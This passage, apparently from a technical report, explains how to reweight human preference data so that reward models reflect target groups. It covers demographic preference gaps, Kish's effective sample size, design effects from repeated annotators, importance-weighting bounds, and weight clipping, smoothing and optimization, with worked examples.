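Some of this variation is inconsistency within a single person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later and asked them to rate and rank four models after the same conversations. Their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time.

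The same experiment tested how much a model gains from fitting individuals. It compared four versions of Llama: the original with no extra tuning, one tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences, one that also learned a short code for each participant, and one given a description of the participant in its prompt. After seeing one answer from each, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. Most of the gain over the original therefore came from shared preferences, at least as far as the training could detect them, though a few dozen judgments per person may be too few to learn what makes that person different.

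### Demographics as stand-ins for values

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) gives a more direct estimate of how much demographics explain, by comparing models that predict individual annotators' ratings of text. The average error was 0.88 when the models used only the text and 0.79, about 10% lower, when they also used the annotator's demographics. Adding survey answers reduced it to 0.69, so the survey captured differences that demographics had missed. These figures may not carry over exactly to choices between chatbot responses, because they are for ratings of single texts.

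The differences also vary by demographic attribute. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive comments were. Black annotators' ratings averaged about 0.29 higher than White annotators' for the same comment, but there was no detectable difference between women's and men's ratings.

Critics object that demographic weighting treats people as representative of their demographic group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named after the statistical term for inferring something about individuals from their group's average, argues that models of annotator disagreement have to go beyond demographics. On this view, a developer who wants answers that suit religious conservatives should ask people about religion and politics instead of giving more weight to everyone over 65. PRISM-X participants seemed to agree. On average, they rated the acceptability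 of methods that learn from stated preferences at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history at 52.

A difference in answer length weakens the critics' evidence from the experiment's test of demographic prompts. Participants gave an average rating of 52 to models prompted only with their demographics, compared with 65 for the individually tuned model. But the prompted models wrote shorter answers, and after the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

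One argument for demographic weights is that often nothing else is available. The few preference datasets that describe their annotators are more likely to record age and gender than values. Weighting toward a population also requires knowing each group's share of it. Petrova and colleagues could look up these shares in census data, but censuses don't record preferences such as a liking for blunt answers. Demographic groups can also be more cohesive than the averages suggest. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset in which annotators overall agreed little, yet many demographic groups agreed internally and differed from the majority, although its analysis was preliminary.

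A group's average preference can be useful even when group membership predicts individual preferences poorly, because group weights aim to recover only the average. But even a perfectly estimated group reward will be a poor match for many members. Where a developer can add a short questionnaire about values, the prediction results support using it together with demographics.

### The size of gap to expect

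For broad groups, the most usable evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found median gaps of 2 to 6 points for gender, marital status, employment, age, education, location and ethnicity. These gaps are between the two most extreme groups, so the gap between one group and everyone else is usually smaller. The larger gaps for religion and English proficiency are based on too few people to be a guide. Ali and colleagues found gaps of roughly 5 to 13 points on the qualities where groups clearly differed, which suggests that the gap can be larger on a specific quality or topic.

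A developer without better data should therefore expect a gap of about 5 percentage points on a mixture of everyday prompts, and consider a gap of 10 large. Groups can differ much more on individual questions, especially when the trait that defines the group is directly relevant to the answer. On an evenly split choice, a gap of 5 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 in Bradley-Terry reward, compared with 2.8 in the running example.

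Even a real difference between groups may not change which response scores higher. If 75% of one group and 70% of another prefer the same response, separate reward models for the two groups would rank the pair the same way. Weights change the ranking only where the groups' majorities prefer different responses. A gap of a few points is worth correcting only if the weights remove more error than they add.

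## The effective sample size of reweighted preference data

A developer needs to know how much noise the weights add before deciding whether a gap of 5 or 10 points between groups is worth correcting. Effective sample size is the usual measure of that noise.

### Kish's formula

The standard formula comes from Leslie Kish, a survey statistician who published it in 1965. Let $z_i$ be the quantity to average, such as 1 if an annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the $z_i$ are independent, that they all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the weights are fixed in advance. The weighted mean then has variance

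$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

An unweighted mean of $N$ judgments has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal and solving for $N$ gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$, the actual number of comparisons, when all weights are equal, and falls toward 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it also equals $n/(1+CV^2)$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For a given $n$, it therefore depends only on how uneven the weights are, so doubling every weight doesn't change it.

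For group weights the formula becomes simpler. Group $g$ supplies $np_g$ comparisons, each with weight $q_g/p_g$, so the weights add up to $n$ and their squares add up to $n\sum_g q_g^2/p_g$. Dividing gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2/p_g}$$

For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 comparisons, 500 of them from a minority. To get the effective sample size, we square each group's target share, divide it by the group's share of the data, add the results, and divide 10,000 by the sum. If the developer wants the minority to count for half, the sum is 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95 = 5.26, and the effective sample size is about 1,900. If the target is the minority alone, the sum is 1/0.05 = 20, and the effective sample size is 500, the number of comparisons the minority supplied.

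The formula reproduces the standard errors given earlier for 1,000 comparisons of one pair. For the half-and-half target, the effective sample size is 190. Both groups split 80 to 20, so each judgment has a variance of 0.16. The standard error is therefore the square root of 0.16/190, or 0.029, as in the table.

### How the loss grows with the target share

| Minority's target share | Weight on each minority comparison | Effective sample size |
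|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 4 | 6,786 |
| 30% | 6 | 4,318 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,900 |
| 75% | 15 | 884 |
| 100% | 20 | 500 |

As the minority's target share rises from 5%, the effective sample size falls slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Doubling the share to 10% reduces the effective sample size by only a twentieth. The drop is steepest at a target share of about 18%, where each further percentage point removes roughly 300 comparisons. By 27%, the effective sample size has halved. Near 100%, each percentage point removes only about 10 comparisons, because few are left.

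With two groups, the curve has a simple equation, in which $p$ and $q$ are the minority's data share and target share:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \dfrac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}}$$

The loss depends on the square of the distance between the two shares, which explains why small corrections are cheap.

Extra comparisons from the majority hardly help. If the developer collects another 90,000 of them and keeps the half-and-half target, the effective sample size rises from 1,900 to 1,990, and no number of additional majority comparisons can raise it above 2,000. Collecting another 500 comparisons from the minority instead would raise it to about 3,600.

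Most of the precision behind the effective sample size of 1,900 comes from the majority's half of the mixture, and the minority's preferences are still estimated from 500 comparisons.

### Many judgments from few people

Even an effective sample size of 500 is usually an overestimate, because the formula treats every comparison as independent when each annotator makes many of them. An annotator who dislikes hedged answers will tend to reject them on every prompt, so that person's tenth judgment adds less information than a new annotator's first.

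Write $\rho$ for the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The mean of $m$ judgments by that person has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is what Kish called the design effect, the variance of an estimate under the sampling method used divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. If the minority's 500 comparisons come from 10 people who made 50 each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 500 comparisons then give an estimate about as precise as 85 independent judgments would.

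When a choice splits evenly, 85 judgments give a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, while 500 give 2.2. The typical gap between broad demographic groups is about 5 points, so a developer who ignored the repetition might mistake a gap of that size for a clear finding when it is no larger than the standard error.

How those 500 comparisons are divided among people makes a large difference.

| People | Comparisons each | Independent judgments, if $\rho$ = 0.1 |
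|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 85 |
| 25 | 20 | 172 |
| 50 | 10 | 263 |
| 100 | 5 | 357 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

One person's comparisons are worth at most $1/\rho$ independent judgments, which is 10 in this example, no matter how many that person makes. Asking the original 10 people for another 50 comparisons each raises the effective sample size from 85 to 92. Recruiting 10 more people to make 50 each would instead double it to 169. The number of people therefore limits what a developer can learn about a group, and the number of pairs matters much less once each person has made about a dozen.

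By the same calculation, the roughly 600 choices by PRISM's 31 Muslim participants are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, but adds only about 30% more to the effective sample size.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. At $\rho$ = 0.02 the 10 people would be worth 253 independent judgments, and at 0.2 only 46. There also isn't one correct value for a dataset. The UN Statistics Division points out in its guidance on household surveys that design effects differ between estimates from the same survey. In preference data, $\rho$ may be high for a liking for long answers, which people carry from prompt to prompt, and close to zero for whether a particular recipe sounds good.

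The effective sample size falls further when some people rate far more comparisons than others. Suppose one of the 10 people made 275 of the 500 comparisons and the other nine made 25 each. With equal weight on every comparison, the data are worth only 29 independent judgments, because one person made more than half of the comparisons. If the developer divides each person's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, as Sana and colleagues do, the figure rises to 75.

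Kish's weighting formula alone would wrongly show the effective sample size falling from 500 to 275 here, because the adjusted weights are uneven. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, an article in survey statistics, notes that Kish derived the formula for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. Some uneven weights make an estimate more precise, as in business surveys where some industries vary much more than others.

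When each person belongs to one group and everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the losses from weighting and from repeated comparisons by the same person multiply. If all 10,000 comparisons come from people who made 50 each, the effective sample size for the half-and-half target is 1,900/5.9, or about 322 independent judgments.

### The second moment in learning theory

Kish's formula concerns a simple average, whereas a developer wants to know how well a trained reward model will do on the target group. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), proved guarantees for that case, and the same sum appears in them. They assume that the weights are known, that the examples are independent and that the loss lies between 0 and 1, as it does if we count the share of pairs a model ranks wrongly. Let $R$ be a model's true error on the target, $\hat R_w$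 its weighted error on the data and $M$ the largest possible weight. For a single model chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The second moment $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is the average squared weight over the data distribution. For group weights it equals $\sum_g q_g^2/p_g$, the denominator of the effective sample size. The last term is therefore the usual margin of error with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $n$.

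With 10,000 independent comparisons and 95% confidence, the two added terms add up to 2.5 percentage points without weights, 5.8 for the half-and-half target and 11.3 for the minority alone. The largest weight accounts for only 0.2 of those 5.8 points, because the bound divides it by the full $n$. If the developer picks the best of 1,000 candidate models on the same data, $\log(1/\delta)$ grows by $\log 1000$ and the half-and-half total rises from 5.8 to 10.9 points.

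These are upper bounds, so the actual error could be much smaller. But Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Under mild conditions, if the set of candidate models includes one that is always wrong, then with some fixed probability at least one candidate's weighted error differs from its true error by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1)/4n}$. The dependence on the second moment is therefore not just a by-product of how the upper bounds were proved.

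Weights based on groups cannot exceed $1/p_g$, but weights based on continuous features of people or texts may be unbounded. Unbounded weights can still reduce the effective sample size very little. A blog post, *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), gives the example of two normal distributions with the same spread and centers 0.05 standard deviations apart. The weights grow without limit far out in the tail, but almost no data fall there, so their second moment is about 1.0025 and the effective sample size falls by about 0.25%. Cortes and colleagues showed that learning still works with unbounded weights if the second moment is finite, although their guarantee then improves more slowly with $n$.

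Learning can fail when the weights' second moment is infinite. In a simulated task with two features, Cortes and colleagues made the training data less spread out than the target. When the spread was 0.75 times the target's, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. A few points far from the center had enormous weights, so the fitted model depended on which of them were sampled.

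Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked how many samples a weighted average needs before it is close to the truth at all. Their answer uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

$$D = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

They proved that about $e^{D}$ samples are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary much across the target. When the target is the minority alone, $e^D$ is 20, which is the number of comparisons a developer must collect on average to get one from the minority. For the half-and-half target, it is 2.3. A developer with 10,000 comparisons has far more than either number, but that doesn't guarantee a precise estimate.

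The threshold becomes a serious obstacle when the weights depend on many features. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to 100 independent yes-or-no traits, each present half the time in the data and 70% of the time in the target. Here $e^D$ is about 3,700, and the threshold could be higher or lower than that by a factor of 50 or more. The second moment of the weights is about 2.8 million.

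The second moment is so much larger because squaring gives rare, huge weights great influence, while the divergence averages their logarithms. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, notes that $e^D$ never exceeds the second moment and can be smaller by any amount. However, the error in the guarantee based on $D$ shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that the required sample size depends on which functions the developer wants to average, so neither measure is correct for every purpose. For preference weights with a handful of known groups, the second moment is more practical because it translates directly into a standard error.

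### The cost of weighting on many attributes

As a developer matches the target on more features, the effective sample size falls or stays the same. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved this for large samples, where $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches one divided by the second moment of the weights. When the attributes are independent, the second moments multiply. Suppose a group makes up half the target population but only 30% of the data. Correcting that one attribute reduces the effective size of a 10,000-comparison dataset to 8,400. Sana and colleagues matched PRISM to US adults on seven attributes. If seven independent attributes were each as imbalanced as the one in this example, correcting them all would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,950.

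In their first experiment, Maia Polo and Vicente drew $d$ features from normal distributions and shifted each mean by $\lambda$ standard deviations in the target. The effective sample size is then a fraction $e^{-d\lambda^2}$ of the actual sample size. With a shift of half a standard deviation, that fraction is 78% for one feature, 8% for 10 and 0.7% for 20. Only the first feature affected the outcome, so the others mattered only through the weights. Decision trees trained with the exact weights became less accurate as features were added, even with a million training examples.

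Maia Polo and Vicente's second experiment used 10 public datasets of up to 8,000 rows, each for both regression and classification. They added columns of pure noise until each dataset had at least 32 features, then split the rows unevenly into training and test sets so that the effective sample size was below 1% of the training data. From 7,200 such splits, they kept the 75 per dataset in which training on the wrong distribution did the most harm.

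On those splits, the exact weights made the average test error worse than no weights in 19 of the 20 tasks, typically by about 30%, even though the splits should have favored weighting because they left the most to correct. Estimated weights did slightly better than exact ones in 19 of the 20 tasks, so the failure can't be due to errors in the estimates and is more likely due to the tiny effective sample size.

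When the researchers first selected a small set of informative features and estimated weights from those alone, the average error was lower than without weights in 15 of the 20 tasks, typically by about 9%. They did not test the selected features without weights, so some of this gain may come from dropping the noise columns. The shifts were also far more extreme than those most demographic corrections address. Still, the experiment supports weighting preference data on the few attributes that predict what people prefer and leaving out those that merely differ between the data and the target.

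### Where effective sample size misleads

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it is easy to calculate before training. But Elvira and colleagues argue that it is hardly a reasonable approximation to the quantity it stands for, the ratio of two variances for a particular estimate.

The formula gives the same number whatever question a developer asks of the data. Elvira and colleagues illustrate this with data that already match the target, where all the weights are 1 and the effective sample size is $n$. Even then, the relative error in the estimated probability of an event grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If 1 in 1,000 comparisons concerns end-of-life care, 10,000 comparisons include about 10 such cases. The minority would supply perhaps one of them, so neither 1,900 nor 500 measures how well the data reveal the minority's preferences about end-of-life care.

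The variance of a weighted loss also depends on which examples have the large weights. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_w) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[w\,\ell^2\big] - R^2\Big)$$

so a large weight does the most damage on an example with a large loss. That combination is to be expected when a model starts from the majority's preferences. Take the pooled reward from the running example, which scores the small group's favorite response 1.2 points too low to tie. The average squared loss is 1.73 on the small group's comparisons and 0.48 on the large group's, and the small group's comparisons are also the ones with the large weights. Kish's formula assumes equal variances and would understate the noise in that loss.

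The formula can also overstate the effective sample size. When Elvira and colleagues estimated a mean from data whose center differed from the target's, it did so at every sample size they tried, and by more as the mismatch grew. When the data had the right center but were more spread out than the target, the weighted estimate was sometimes more precise than one from an equally large sample from the target. The true effective sample size is then greater than $n$, but the formula's result never exceeds $n$. The result also never falls below 1, even if the weighted estimate's true variance is infinite.

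The formula also overstates the effective sample size when examples are copied. Instead of weighting, a developer could include each of the minority's 500 comparisons 19 times, so that both groups have 9,500. Every row then has the same weight, and the formula gives 19,000. But the training objective is the same as with the half-and-half weights, and the data contain no more information than before, so the developer has to calculate the effective sample size from the original comparisons.

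A more dangerous failure occurs when the sample is missing the most important examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis imagine a dataset drawn uniformly from $N$ items, while the target puts half of its probability on one of them. With 100,000 items and a sample of 1,000, there is a 99% chance that this item does not appear. All the observed weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the sample misses half of the target's probability.

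A developer would notice that a group is absent if the data recorded groups, but could miss the gap when calculating weights from the text of prompts. The average weight provides a partial check. It should be close to 1 if the weights are exact ratios of probabilities, but in this example it is only 0.5. The check no longer works once the developer has rescaled the weights to average 1, as training code often does.

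Estimating the variance from the same sample is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however far apart the data and the target are. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total, and trusting the average only if the expected share is below about 1%. This check also fails on their example with the missing item, but it catches many ordinary failures.

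For preference data, the check is more useful when applied to people than to individual comparisons. Under the half-and-half target, each minority comparison has only 0.1% of the total weight, but if 10 people made all 500, each person has 5% on average.

Estimates from small weighted samples also tend to err in a predictable direction. Kouw and Loog estimated a fixed classifier's error on 10,000 simulated datasets that were less spread out than the target. The estimates were correct on average, but most were too low and a minority were much too high. With two examples per dataset, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it, while with 32 the imbalance nearly disappeared. They used a single feature and expect more features to require larger samples. A developer who tests a reward model on a few heavily weighted people could therefore usually see an error rate that is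 too low. Kouw and Loog found that the direction reverses when the data are more spread out than the target.

Effective sample size measures variance, not bias. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias, though Elvira and colleagues note that it can be far from negligible in small samples. The bias from group members who never joined the pool may be larger, but it doesn't change the effective sample size. Clipping the weights raises the effective sample size while adding bias, so a developer who judged weights by this number alone would always choose not to weight the data.

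## Clipping, flattening and the best amount of weight

The most accurate reward model usually comes from weights that fall between uniform and the full ratio of target to data probabilities. Several methods shrink large weights, and all of them lower the variance but add bias, because the weighted data no longer match the target.

### Clipping, flattening and relative weights

Write $r = q/p$ for the full ratio. Clipping, flattening and relative weighting replace it with

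$$w_{\text{clip}} = \min(r, c), \qquad w_{\text{flat}} = r^{\gamma}, \qquad w_{\text{rel}} = \frac{q}{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)p} = \frac{r}{\alpha r + 1 - \alpha}$$

Clipping lowers every weight above the cap $c$ to $c$. Flattening raises every ratio to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the weights equal the full ratio when $\gamma$ is 1 and are all equal when $\gamma$ is 0. Relative weights mix a share $\alpha$ of the target distribution into the ratio's denominator, so they equal the full ratio when $\alpha$ is 0 and are all 1 when $\alpha$ is 1.

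Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues proposed relative weights in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011). These weights never exceed $1/\alpha$, even where the plain ratio is infinite, as *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) points out. Kimura and Hino consider them more stable to compute than flattened weights, which start from the plain ratio. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses relative ratios to align language models. Its error bound shrinks at the same rate as one based on plain ratios, but with much smaller constants.

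The table shows the results of applying each method to 10,000 comparisons, 5% of them from a minority that should carry half the total weight. The last column uses the preference rates from the running example, in which 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority prefer the first response.

| Method | Weights (minority, majority) | Minority's share of total weight | Effective sample size | Estimated share preferring the first response |
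|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 10 and 0.53 | 50% | 1,900 | 0.50 |
| Clipped at 5 | 5 and 0.53 | 33% | 3,717 | 0.40 |
| Relative, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 5.3 and 0.55 | 33% | 3,707 | 0.40 |
| Flattened, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 3.2 and 0.73 | 19% | 7,180 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 1 and 1 | 5% | 10,000 | 0.23 |

With two known groups, all of these methods simply give the minority a smaller share. The bias is the change in that share times the gap between the groups. Clipping at 5 lowers the estimate by 10 percentage points when the groups differ by 60 points, but by less than 1 point when they differ by 5.

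None of the three methods helps if the target is the minority alone, because the majority's weight of 0 stays 0 and the developer still trains on 500 comparisons. To use the majority's data, the developer has to set the minority's share of the target below 100%.

### Weights with a long tail

The choice of method matters more when weights vary from one comparison to the next, as they do when a developer matches many attributes or the text of prompts. A few weights can then be very large. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a rule by Ionides that caps each weight at $\sqrt{n}$ times the average weight, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The cap guarantees a finite variance but makes the largest weights too small. With 10,000 comparisons, the cap is 100 times the average, so it would not affect group weights of 10 or 20.

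Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, give a theoretical argument for a similar cap, $\sqrt{nV^2}$, where $V^2$ is an upper bound on the second moment of the weights. They study kernel ridge regression, which fits flexible curves but penalizes complicated ones. They prove that clipping at this cap gives nearly the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve under covariate shift. For a model with $D$ coefficients, that error is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to $DV^2/n$, which is roughly the number of coefficients divided by the effective sample size. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) applies the same kind of clipping to more general losses.

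This cap wouldn't limit the weight on a small group either. If the target is one group with data share $p$, then $V^2 = 1/p$, and the cap is below the group's weight only if $np < 1$, which means the developer expects fewer than one comparison from the group. The theory therefore supports clipping rare, extreme weights, but gives little guidance on how much weight a small group should have.

Ma and colleagues show that unweighted ridge regression is nearly optimal if the importance ratios have a known upper limit and the penalty is smaller than it would be without covariate shift. Their proof assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't apply when groups disagree about the same responses.

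Survey statisticians have long clipped weights, a practice they call trimming. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, trace extreme weights to causes such as unplanned subsampling and adjustments for people who did not respond. The US National Center for Education Statistics explains that trimming adds some bias in the hope of a larger reduction in variance. Elliott notes in *Model averaging methods for weight trimming* that weighting without trimming can increase the total error.

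One survey rule caps weights at a multiple of the median. In the half-and-half example, the median weight is the majority's 0.53. A cap at three times the median would lower the minority's weight from 10 to 1.6 and its share of the total weight from 50% to 14%, undoing most of the correction. NCES describes extreme weights as large weights that a survey's designers did not anticipate. A developer who deliberately gave a group a large weight should trim only the unplanned variation within the group.

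Clipping also discards information, because every weight above the cap becomes the same. Vehtari and colleagues developed Pareto smoothing to preserve the overall shape of the tail:

1. Take the $M$ largest ratios, where $M$ is the smaller of $n/5$ and $3\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 comparisons, $M$ is 300.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to these ratios. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $k$, and a larger $k$ means a heavier tail.
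3. Replace the ratios, in order of size, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution.
4. Lower any new weight that exceeds the largest original ratio to that ratio.

In the third step, the $z$-th smallest of the $M$ ratios becomes

$$u + \sigma\,\frac{v^{-k} - 1}{k}, \qquad v = \frac{M - z + 0.5}{M}$$

where $u$ is the threshold above which the tail begins, and $v$ is roughly the share of the tail that is at least as large as this ratio. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. The bias is usually smaller than with clipping, because the largest weights keep different values.

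The estimate of $k$ also indicates whether the weighted average is trustworthy. If $k$ is 0.5 or more, the weights have infinite variance, and if it is 1 or more, their mean is infinite too. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found that smoothed estimates remained useful up to a $k$ of about 0.7. The current threshold is stricter for small samples. According to *New sample size specific diagnostic threshold for Pareto k*, it is the smaller of 0.7 and $1 - 1/\log_{10} n$, which gives 0.5 for 100 examples and 0.67 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the effective sample size reported by loo, the R package that implements the method, is too high, according to its *pareto-k-diagnostic* documentation.

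A developer can calculate $k$ for the products of weight and loss as well as for the weights alone. Vehtari and colleagues recommend such checks, which show whether large weights coincide with large losses. Kish's formula for effective sample size can't show this. But Pareto smoothing doesn't help when there are only two group weights. In the half-and-half example, the 300 largest weights are all 10, so there is no tail to smooth.

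### The best share for a small group

The rules so far use only the weights, but the best amount of weight also depends on how much the groups differ. Holstege and colleagues derived this dependence for linear regression with $d$ features and an intercept. They assume two groups with the same slopes and different intercepts, so for any given features, one group's average outcome is higher than the other's by a constant $\Delta$. The noise around each prediction has variance $\sigma^2$.

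Let $p$ be the minority's share of the data, $q$ its share of the target, and $s$ the share of total weight that it gets in training. For a large sample, the expected squared error on the target is approximately $\sigma^2$ plus a squared bias and a variance:

$$B^2(s) = \big[q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2\big]\Delta^2$$

$$V(s) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{s^2}{p} + \frac{(1-s)^2}{1-p}\right]\frac{d+1}{n}$$

The bias term is smallest at $s = q$, the full importance weights. It isn't zero there unless the target contains only one group, because a single prediction can't fit two groups that differ. The variance term equals $\sigma^2$ times the number of coefficients divided by the effective sample size, so it is smallest at $s = p$, where the weights are equal.

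Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives $(s-q) + \eta(s-p) = 0$, so the best share is

$$s^* = \frac{q + \eta p}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

The best share is a weighted average of the target share $q$ and the data share. For a small minority, $\eta$ is roughly the number of coefficients per minority comparison, multiplied by $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. As the sample grows, $\eta$ approaches zero and the best share approaches $q$.

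$\eta$ also determines whether full weighting or no weighting gives the larger error. The error is a quadratic function of $s$, so it rises equally on both sides of $s^*$. When $\eta$ is 1, the best share is halfway between $p$ and $q$, and the two options give the same error. When $\eta$ is above 1, a developer limited to those two options should leave the data unweighted.

Suppose the target is the minority alone, with $p = 0.05$, $n = 10{,}000$, 100 coefficients including the intercept, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Then $\eta$ is about $0.21/\Delta^2$. The last three columns of the table show the sum of squared bias and variance.

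| Gap $\Delta$ | Best share $s^*$ | Weight on each minority comparison | Error at the best share | Error with the minority alone | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 16.7 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.913 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.019 |

At a gap of 1, the minority should have most of the weight, and using only its data is nearly as good. At a gap of 0.1, using only minority data gives about ten times the error of equal weights, and the best weights improve on equal weights by only about 2%. Using only minority data and using equal weights give the same error at a gap of 0.46.

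Preference data are usually closer to the bottom of the table. A choice that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the typical gap of 5 percentage points between broad groups corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 0.1. The best weight for a minority comparison is then about twice that for a majority comparison, even though the developer cares only about the minority. For a gap of 10 points, the best share is 20%.

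These figures are only a rough guide for reward models. In a Bradley-Terry model, a constant added to one group's rewards cancels out, so the groups can differ only in their slopes. The bias formula still works if we replace $\Delta^2$ with the average squared difference between the groups' predictions, though differing slopes add some variance that the formula omits. This average can be much larger than the mean gap suggests. If two groups differ by 20 points on a tenth of prompts and agree on the rest, the mean gap is 2 points, but the square root of the average squared gap is 6.3.

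Other features of preference data lower the best share. If every annotator makes 50 comparisons and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the data carry about as much information as a sixth as many independent judgments. The best share at a gap of 1 then falls from 0.83 to about 0.47. With 4,096 coefficients, as in the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it would be about 0.15. That last figure is especially rough, because the formula assumes far more comparisons than coefficients and ignores any penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

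The developer also has to estimate the gap, and the minority's small sample makes that estimate noisy. With 500 minority comparisons and 9,500 from the majority, the estimated gap on an evenly split choice has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A true gap of 5 points could therefore appear as 0.5 to 9.5 points, for which the formula gives best shares from 5% to 19%. Even the highest share is far below 100%, so the developer can be fairly confident that a modest weight is better than an extreme one.

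### Choosing weights by validation

For models other than this simple regression, Holstege and colleagues use an algorithm to find the weights. It starts from the standard weights, trains the model, and measures the loss on separate validation data, weighted by the full importance weights. It then calculates how a small change in each group's share would affect that loss, adjusts the shares, and retrains the model. Because it tunes only a few shares, the algorithm is less likely to overfit the validation data than one that tunes a weight for every example.

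They tested it on three classification datasets that each contain a very small group. Waterbirds has photos of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and its smallest group is water birds on land. CelebA has photos of celebrities labeled by hair color, and its smallest group is blond men. MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and its smallest group is pairs that contain a negation but don't contradict each other. The target gave every group equal weight. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, with standard and optimized group weights.

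| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average over groups, standard | Average over groups, optimized | Worst group, standard | Worst group, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 638 of 50,000 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 76.1 |

The gain in average accuracy was largest on Waterbirds, which has by far the smallest minority. The researchers also optimized the weights of four other methods on each dataset, bringing the total to 15 tests. In 12 of them, the optimized measure improved significantly at the 10% level. The clearest failure was on CelebA, with a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. Optimizing its weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.2% to 75.6%.

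The researchers then repeated the CelebA test of group weights with less data. Optimizing the weights helped most with about 10% of the dataset and less with 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small. If the groups keep their proportions, the validation set has about 17 photos of blond men at 10% of the data and about 8 at 5%. A developer with a few hundred comparisons from a target group faces the same problem, because every comparison set aside for choosing weights can't be used for training.

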